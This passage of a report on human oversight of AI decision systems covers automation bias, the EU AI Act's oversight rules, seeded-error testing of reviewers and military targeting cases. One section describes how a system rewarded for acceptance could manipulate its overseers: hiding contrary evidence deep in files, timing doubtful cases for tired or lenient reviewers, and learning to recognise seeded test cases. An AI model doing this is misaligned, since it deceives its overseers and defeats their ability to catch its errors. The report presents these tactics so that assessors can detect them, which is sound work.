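An organisation chart would have shown supervision in both cases. An assessor can learn more by asking for ten recent cases in which a reviewer rejected a recommendation and following each one to its final outcome. If the organisation can't find ten, the system may be very good or the reviewers may have given up, and the assessor will need other evidence to tell which.

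### Evidence that the system did not choose

An overseer has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation to reduce the risk. She needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she intervened, but she doesn't need to understand every calculation. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the information is available, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Each failure needs a different remedy, since better training won't help a reviewer who can't open the database that holds the evidence.

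IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows that professional knowledge isn't enough for effective oversight. The EDPS reports that it recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in some cases, and that rare cancers were a particular concern because its training hadn't covered them adequately. Its providers expected oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the software to challenge it confidently.

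Oversight is harder when the system under review also supplies the evidence for reviewing it. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for water damage and writes in its summary of the file that the pipe had leaked for months. The summary leaves out a plumber's report, in the same file, that the pipe burst overnight. A reviewer who checks only the summary for contradictions will find none and may approve a wrongful refusal.

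An explanation of the recommendation may not help, since it usually comes from the same system. The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among its twelve assumptions, and cites a study in which simple explanations attached to wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments. The reviewer needs at least one source that the software didn't prepare, such as the original file or a phone call to the plumber.

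The order in which she sees things also matters. A judge who first sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues mention two ways to reduce it: making people think about a case for a while before they decide, or withholding the system's output until they have made up their minds. The first seems to help somewhat, though it makes people less willing to accept the system.

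### Attention, workload and practice

Self-control, in this sense, means the overseer can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. She can lose it through exhaustion, illness or the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where the work may be so uneventful that a normal person can't keep her mind from wandering.

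Simple arithmetic will often show that an organisation has given a reviewer more work than she can do properly. Suppose an insurer gives her 240 claims in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. However conscientious she is, she can check only 32 claims and has to let the other 208 through unchecked.

A low error rate can harm an overseer's attention as much as a high caseload. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, and she picks her 32 daily claims at random, she will come across an error about once every 16 working days. The rest of the time, she would get the same result by approving every claim without checking it. This tends to lead to "learned carelessness", a term Sterz and colleagues cite. They point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system seems reliable, so automation bias can develop in sensible people.

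The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is doing it well. If the computer works faster than the operator can follow, the operator can't check its steps and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task".

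Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose skills they seldom use. The automatic system does the routine work that operators used to practise on, and hands over to them when something unusual happens and the work is hardest. So a more reliable system can leave its overseer less prepared when it fails. A claims reviewer who has spent three years approving assessments may have forgotten how to estimate the cost of a flooded kitchen from photographs.

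When decisions are slower, a reviewer can check the system's answer independently. A caseworker with an hour and the original file can work out a benefit claim herself and compare her answer with the system's. But an organisation that gives her an hour for every claim loses much of the time the software was meant to save. The assessor should therefore ask how often each reviewer decides a case from scratch, and whether anyone compares the results with the system's.

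### What the reviewer wants

An overseer has fitting intentions if she intends to reduce risks and gives proper weight to the other interests involved. Many organisations undermine such intentions by rewarding the wrong thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. New staff with the same targets would probably have done the same.

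Sterz and colleagues also warn about giving one person two jobs that can conflict. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them may find that correcting it makes her look worse at choosing candidates. An insurer would create the same conflict by asking a manager whose bonus depends on low payouts to check whether its system refuses too many claims.

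Good personal values may not be enough to resist such pressure. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### When disagreeing is riskier than being wrong

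Even a well-meaning reviewer may approve a recommendation she thinks is mistaken. If she rejects it and turns out to be wrong, people will ask why she ignored the system, but she can blame the system if she follows a bad recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes how this affects decisions.

One of their examples is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost a, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to return to court has a cost b. Let p be the judge's estimate of the risk after she has considered everything, including the recommendation. Release has an expected cost of p × b and jail has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, so she should release the defendant if

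p ≤ a / (a + b)

Now suppose that the system recommends jail, and that a wrongful release against its advice costs the judge an extra amount d in criticism or damage to her career. She will then release the defendant only if

p ≤ a / (a + b + d)

For example, let a be 1, b be 3 and d be 6. Without the personal penalty, she would release anyone with a risk of up to 25%, but the penalty lowers that limit to 10%. She will therefore jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 20%, although by her own estimate the expected harm to society is 0.8 from jailing and 0.6 from release.

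Overseers are often penalized more for one kind of error than for the other. If a judge jails a defendant whom the system recommended releasing, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people less likely to follow the recommendation and never improves their decisions. The penalty has no effect when the reviewer is certain of the right answer, because she expects no mistake. It matters most in doubtful cases, where an independent opinion would be most useful. In some settings, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. For example, if a system's advice is no better than a coin toss, the judge learns nothing about the defendant from it, but her limit still drops from 25%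 to 10% every time it recommends jail.

They suggest letting the system answer "don't know" in borderline cases. If a "don't know" carries no penalty, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as the person or the system alone. These results come from a model in which people weigh probabilities correctly apart from the extra penalty, and the paper doesn't measure the size of that penalty in any real court or hospital. An assessor can roughly estimate it by comparing what happened to staff who were wrong when they followed the system with what happened to staff who were wrong when they overrode it. A rule that requires written justification only for rejecting the system's advice already penalizes disagreement.

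The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem with blame, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The EDPS quotes a passage about an Air France crash in which Elish wrote that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is "something humans do not do well". The EDPS adds that the label "pilot error" often hides bad training, flawed procedures and poorly designed controls.

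Elish describes an overseer who gets blamed whatever she does, while McLaughlin and Spiess describe one who can protect herself by agreeing with the recommendation. Blaming reviewers equally for every bad outcome may be very unfair, but it gives them no reason to favour the recommendation. The bias towards accepting it comes from the extra blame they get for disagreeing.

The four conditions also help decide who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for preventing a harm, though they caution that legal responsibility may differ. If an assessor finds that a reviewer had two minutes, a misleading summary and no working override, the oversight was ineffective and the moral responsibility for its failure lies with someone else.

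### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
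- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg on how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The provider, which develops the system, decides what oversight it needs and either builds in the measures or describes them in the instructions. The deployer, which uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Private users have no such duty. Lauber-Rönsberg also noted that the obligations don't cover systems that only perform a "preparatory task", and asked how courts should read that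 exception. A broad reading could exempt software that assembles the file on which a reviewer relies.

The list covers causal power well and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues note that it mentions the system's output but not its input, so a reviewer could interpret a refusal perfectly without learning that the plumber's report was missing. The list barely addresses intentions, although the Act's fines give organisations a reason to care about them. In *Better together?* (2025), Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi also criticise the Act for lacking provisions on oversight by organisations and on how long human oversight should last.

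None of this is binding yet. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect, six days before the original deadline. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

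| Kind of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining can change a system's behaviour a great deal without anyone redesigning it, so software that keeps learning could stay exempt. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where laws on regulated products already protect people at least as well as the Act, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited for AI in those products. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so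 it doesn't protect civilians whom those systems place on target lists.

### When the system gains from a weaker overseer

Article 14 treats over-reliance as a tendency of the overseer, but training may also reward the system for encouraging it. A system scored on how often people accept its recommendations does better when the overseer loses concentration. Industrial controllers like those Bainbridge discussed could bore their operators, but they didn't score any better as a result.

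Suppose such a system makes 100 recommendations on benefit claims, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. The caseworker accepts 76 of the 80 correct ones. She accepts 8 of the 20 wrong ones if the document that most strongly contradicts the recommendation appears on her first screen, and 18 if it is on page 40.

| Position of the contrary document | Recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
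|---|---|---|
| First screen | 84 of 100 | 8 |
| Page 40 | 94 of 100 | 18 |

Moving the document raises the score by 10 points. If the document stayed on the first screen, the system would have to cut its errors from 20 to about 2 to gain as much. Changing the order of the pages could easily be simpler to learn in training.

The system might also get more approvals for weak cases by presenting them at the end of a shift, when the caseworker is tired, or by sending them to colleagues who rarely object. If a case counts as accepted when nobody responds in time, the system could get more doubtful cases accepted by delivering them just before the deadline.

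Some recommended aids to oversight could also weaken it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs that most need review, so that people have fewer to read. This works if the selector is independent, but a system that selects from its own outputs and gains from their acceptance has an incentive to mark doubtful cases as routine. Letting the system answer "don't know" has a similar weakness. A system scored on its total number of acceptances would lose points by giving that answer, while one scored on the share accepted would gain by giving it wherever it predicted an objection, even if the answer it withheld was right.

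An assessor can check in the design documents whether the overseer's acceptance of recommendations is used to train the system or choose between versions of it, and whether the system influences what the overseer sees or when she sees it. It is harder to judge from outside whether there are enough cases for the system to learn what gets its recommendations accepted.

So far, the evidence that training can weaken an overseer's epistemic access comes from the laboratory, including the tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues warn about workplace productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. These targets reflect the owner's aim, but they make the learned incentive more dangerous because a hurried reviewer is less likely to read as far as page 40.

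To look for the effect directly, the assessor could take 200 old files and have someone who hasn't seen the system's summaries mark the strongest document supporting each recommendation and the strongest one opposing it. She would then run the files through every saved version of the system. Suppose the opposing document appeared on the first screen in 70% of files under the first version and 40% under the sixth, while the supporting document stayed at 70%. A layout fault would probably have affected both. If no manager had asked for the change, a learned incentive would be the best explanation.

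## How to measure whether human review catches errors

An organisation can give its reviewers authority, time and the original files, and still not know how many errors they catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to test oversight. An inspector can work through a checklist, confirming for example that there is a stop button and that staff know about their tendency to over-trust the system. The inspector can instead run a trial and count how many bad outputs the reviewers stop. The checklist is cheaper, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers missed most errors.

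### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers reject, is a poor measure of whether they catch errors, though software can count rejections automatically. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 48. Reviewer A studies the files, and 30 of the 48 rejected recommendations are wrong. Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects at random, so on average only about 5 of the 48 are wrong.

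| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | 30% | 4.8% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 2% | 4.8% |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 7.4% | 10% |

An assessor needs the detection rate, shown in the second row. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell A from B. If he decides that 4.8% is too low and sets a minimum, reviewers can reach it by rejecting more cases at random.

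The assessor also needs the third row. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. This idea from psychology treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones as separate from her general readiness to reject. Suppose A's manager tells her to be stricter, but she gets no better at telling them apart. The standard model assumes that her impressions of wrong and correct cases follow bell curves of equal width. Under that model, if her detection rate rises from 30% to 50%, the share of correct recommendations she rejects rises from 2% to about 6%. She catches 20 more errors and rejects about 39 more correct recommendations.

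In yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a recommendation reverses it, review makes the results more accurate only if

detection rate × share of recommendations that are wrong > false rejection rate × share that are right

The system alone is right 90% of the time, compared with 91.2% when A reviews its output and 86.2% when B does. If developers then halve the system's errors and A works as before, she will correct 15 mistakes and introduce 19, so her review will make the results slightly worse. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If stopping a wrongful strike matters much more than delaying a justified one, her review is still worthwhile.

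### Planting known errors

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One approach is to wait for real errors to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-generated work, how severe they were and how long they took to find. This is worth doing, but many errors never surface. If a reviewer wrongly approves the refusal of a benefit and the claimant doesn't appeal, the records will show a correct decision.

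Real errors may also be too rare for a reliable measurement. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed AI prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists harmfully adopted the wrong prediction in 12 of those 120, or 10%. As a share of all observations this is 0.2%, which sounds negligible because most observations had no wrong prediction to adopt.

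Airports solve the problem by supplying the errors themselves. As *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains, software projects fictional weapons and other threats onto X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. An assessor can do the same with seeded errors, known mistakes that she places among a system's real outputs. The steps below adapt the protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which deals with AI judgement in science:

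1. Take closed cases and have experts establish the right answer without seeing the system's recommendation.
2. Introduce one known mistake into some of the cases, and leave the others correct so that false rejections can be counted too.
3. Add both kinds to the reviewers' ordinary work at random times and in the ordinary format.
4. Record whether the reviewer rejects each case, her reason, and how long she took.
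5. Stop the seeded cases before they take effect, and then tell the reviewer which they were.

The reviewer's reason for rejecting a case matters because someone who rejects cases at random will catch some seeded errors by luck. *Known Good, Known Bad* also compares how reviewers perform under ordinary conditions and when explicitly told to audit. If they find 70% of the errors when told to look for them and 30% in their ordinary work, they have the skill, and the organisation should look at their workload and incentives.

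For some decisions, experts must first agree on what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair by the developer's standard, but an overseer could reasonably disagree. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether the overseer was wrong to approve the list.

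#### Making the errors realistic

Seeded errors should resemble the system's own mistakes, which the assessor can collect from appeals and corrections. Often the best method is to alter the input, for example by inserting an outdated phone record, and let the system write its usual summary. A clumsy summary written by the assessor would give the error away. The assessor should also plant omissions, such as deleting the flag that marks a school next to a target in a training exercise.

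Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be the kind a learned incentive would produce, such as a wrongful refusal where the document that contradicts it is on page 40 of the file. If reviewers catch 60% of the cases with outdated records but only 15% of the incentive-driven errors, their average might look acceptable even though they would offer little protection against a system that benefits when its recommendations are accepted.

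The assessor should keep a set of errors from the first version of the system and reuse them with reviewers who haven't seen them. If reviewers catch the old errors as often as before but miss more of the new version's errors, the system's mistakes have become harder to spot. If they miss more of both, the reviewers or their working conditions have probably changed. Wen and colleagues found the first pattern after training a model on human approval, which made its wrong answers more convincing.

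#### Hiding them and preventing harm

Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which cases are seeded. Only a few people should have the list of seeded cases, and no reviewer should get a case they have handled before.

Each seeded case needs a hidden tag that makes the software block it whatever the reviewer decides, and the assessor should test the block before the trial starts. Developers must also keep seeded cases out of the training data. Otherwise, each planted error that a reviewer approves becomes an example for the system to imitate. Seeded cases also take time away from real ones, so a busy emergency ward should run the test on closed files in separate sessions. A targeting cell should do the same because a failed block there could kill someone.

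### How many seeded errors are enough

To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an assessor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires about 81 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01). A margin of 5 points requires about 323. With only 30 errors, the margin is about 16 points, so the true rate could be from 14% to 46%.

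Those 81 errors give one figure for a whole team. Measuring each reviewer separately takes about 81 errors per reviewer, and measuring each type of error separately takes about 81 of each type. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data before judging individual screeners, using a large and representative library of threats, and adjusting for how hard each image is. Without the adjustment for difficulty, a screener who happens to get the crowded bags will look careless.

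Nine reviewers who each see 100 real recommendations and one seeded error a day will produce 81 results in nine working days. If 10% of the real recommendations are wrong, the seeded errors raise the overall error rate only to 10.9%. But if one in 500 is wrong, they make errors about six times as common. People are better at finding things that turn up often, so the measured detection rate would then probably be too high, and the assessor should seed fewer errors over a longer period.

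### Gaming the measurement

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded cases by a missing reference number, or warn each other about them. They may also reject everything doubtful while the test is running, which will show up as more false rejections. Managers can inflate the result too, by choosing easy errors, running the test in a quiet week, or counting a case as caught when the reviewer only passed it to a colleague. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the errors and the dates, and define what counts as a catch before the test begins.

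The system can also distort the result if it helps decide which cases people review. If developers keep the versions that flag the most seeded errors for review, they may end up with one that recognises the format of the seeded cases but still marks its own doubtful recommendations as routine.

Independent experts can check these results by deciding a random sample of real cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. If reviewers caught half of the seeded errors but only a fifth of the real ones in the sample, the seeded errors were too easy to catch, and the lower figure is the better estimate of how often reviewers catch real errors.

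### Human alone, system alone, and both

A detection rate doesn't show whether the combination of person and system is better than either alone. To learn that, the assessor can assign similar cases at random to three arms: a person without the system, the system without a person, and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

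| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with AI in both cases, so a study without an AI-only arm would have counted both as successes. But for the hotel reviews, adding a human made the results worse than when the AI worked alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. It beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises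 a similar question about how often doctors who diagnose 80% of patients correctly will recognize the errors of a system that diagnoses 90% correctly.

Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 in open-ended tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

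These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are outdated as a measure of what AI can do. Systems have improved a great deal since then, and more tasks are probably now like judging hotel reviews, where the AI alone outperformed people, than like identifying birds, where people alone outperformed the AI. The results also varied widely, and nearly all the experiments measured average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be valuable if she stops the few errors that would do the most damage.

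### Radiologists and false suggestions

Experiments that deliberately supply wrong advice come closer to measuring a detection rate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
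|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The study compared readings made with good and bad advice but didn't compare either with unaided readings, so we can't tell how many of those mammograms they would have misread anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

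In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI results influenced very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With only nine readers, the study can't establish that experts are immune, but it suggests that an assessor should report results separately by experience.

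### Aircraft, cadets and job applicants

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. The researchers then usually gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most.

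Having a little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer than having none. But the switching rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because it counts both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a right answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task in an earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

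Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, but adjusting for this didn't remove the gap. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is less certain because, judging by the number of rounds, it may include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it.

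Reviewers can override a system often without catching the right errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the European experiment on hiring and lending described earlier. The researchers assigned 1,411 professionals to work alone, with a system that ignored gender and nationality, or with one that used both and strongly favoured men. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done months earlier, in an addition test for hiring or a lending game for loans.

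Participants often ignored both systems, choosing the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were far apart. The biased system still shifted their choices against women, whom participants working alone had slightly favoured, even though an override rate near 45% might look like vigorous oversight. Participants also earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned more by always following it. Some overrides of the fair system matched participants' own preferences about applicants, and so introduced bias that the system didn't have.

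### Physicians and language models

Newer trials plant errors in language models' advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 2025. Half received ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians given the errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with bad advice was about 28 points.

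A warning can recover some of that. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, again with errors in three. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing three other language models' confidence in each answer, and they scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings. Because the other models did part of the error detection, the result supports adding a second, independent check more than it supports relying on human vigilance.

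*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both good and bad reliance without planting errors. In 736 decisions about skin conditions, 46 physicians first answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

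Physicians often gave up correct answers when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one, a weakness the average obscures. They kept their correct answers in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the assistant. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, an assessor should include wrong answers that a real source seems to support, because errors without such support may be far easier to catch.

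*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Detection rates from these studies therefore can't replace a trial in the organisation's own workplace, with its caseload and deadlines.

### When review helps, and in what order

Human review helps most when the person has information the system lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists did better when given contextual information about a case, but that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both drew partly on the same information. If an AI prediction and a radiologist's reading are both based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement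 between a scan and a blood test. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI.

Results also depend on whether reviewers decide before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who decides first can't anchor on the recommendation, but she can't use it while she thinks either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points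 higher.

This improves on an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians in that trial scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The AI can also anchor on the reviewer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer. A second opinion is a much weaker check if it starts from the first, so the system should complete its analysis without seeing the reviewer's.

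Seeing the AI's answer first may have helped in this trial because the AI was usually right. It might not help people catch the AI's mistakes, and the trial included no planted errors. An organisation can test this by randomly assigning its seeded errors to two groups, one where reviewers see the AI's answer first and one where they make their own judgement first. It would need about 90 errors in each group to distinguish a 30% detection rate from a 50% one.

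## How oversight failed in military targeting

Armed forces don't publish how often the officers who approve targets catch mistakes. Most of what outsiders know comes from inquiries, leaks and anonymous officials, usually after a strike has killed the wrong people. These cases can show how oversight fails but not how often, because the public seldom hears about it when an officer removes a school from a target list.

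### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating the American Patriot missile system, which can fire with or without an operator's approval, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Because of how it was flying, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile coming towards them and, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

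The Patriot crew had few ways to check the software's classification. Patriot units send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed. Much of the unit's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had no direct link to a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

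On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the radar showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado. An officer ordered them to be made ready in case the missile was real, but the system was in auto-fire mode and fired at once.

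Patriots destroyed both aircraft, but investigators emphasized different causes. The British inquiry listed many, including the Tornado's faulty equipment, overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, and the crew's training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In this war, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

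The crew that hit the Tornado had causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, because they could have held their fire. They lacked another, epistemic access, and one minute was too short to get it. The officer in the second case had the power to keep the launchers on standby but apparently didn't realise that making them ready would fire them. Both cases were plain errors, since the software followed fixed rules and had no incentive to destroy a friendly aircraft.

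### Lavender

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a real missile would have reached them within moments. Israeli officers choosing whom to bomb in Gaza faced no such threat, but some decided even faster, according to *+972 Magazine*.

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to Yuval Abraham for an investigation in +972 Magazine. They said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since these groups have no female fighters. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

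Officers could have checked the intelligence behind a score, such as intercepted calls, but the sources said nobody required them to. The air force then often bombed the targets at home, with their families. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the magazine's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system made errors up to 10% of the time.

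That 10% came from the army's own check of a few hundred names early in the war. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. We can't infer how many of them the army killed, since it didn't attack everyone on the list. But the 20-second check could hardly have removed them, because it would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but miss any man who shared a militant's name or had a phone that once belonged to one.

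The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Time stamps on the approvals and records of which files officers opened would settle much of this dispute, but the military hasn't released them. The six insiders' accounts are good evidence that some units worked as the magazine described, but they can't establish that every unit did.

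If their account is right, officers lacked self-control in the sense used earlier, because the pace left no time to examine anything. They also lacked epistemic access, although the evidence existed. They may also have lacked fitting intentions, since the sources described constant pressure to produce more targets. The wrong names on the list look like plain errors, but the owner intended, or at least chose, to accept a 10% error rate and a 20-second review. No published account suggests that Lavender learned to select people whom officers would approve quickly.

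### Project Maven and the count from Somalia

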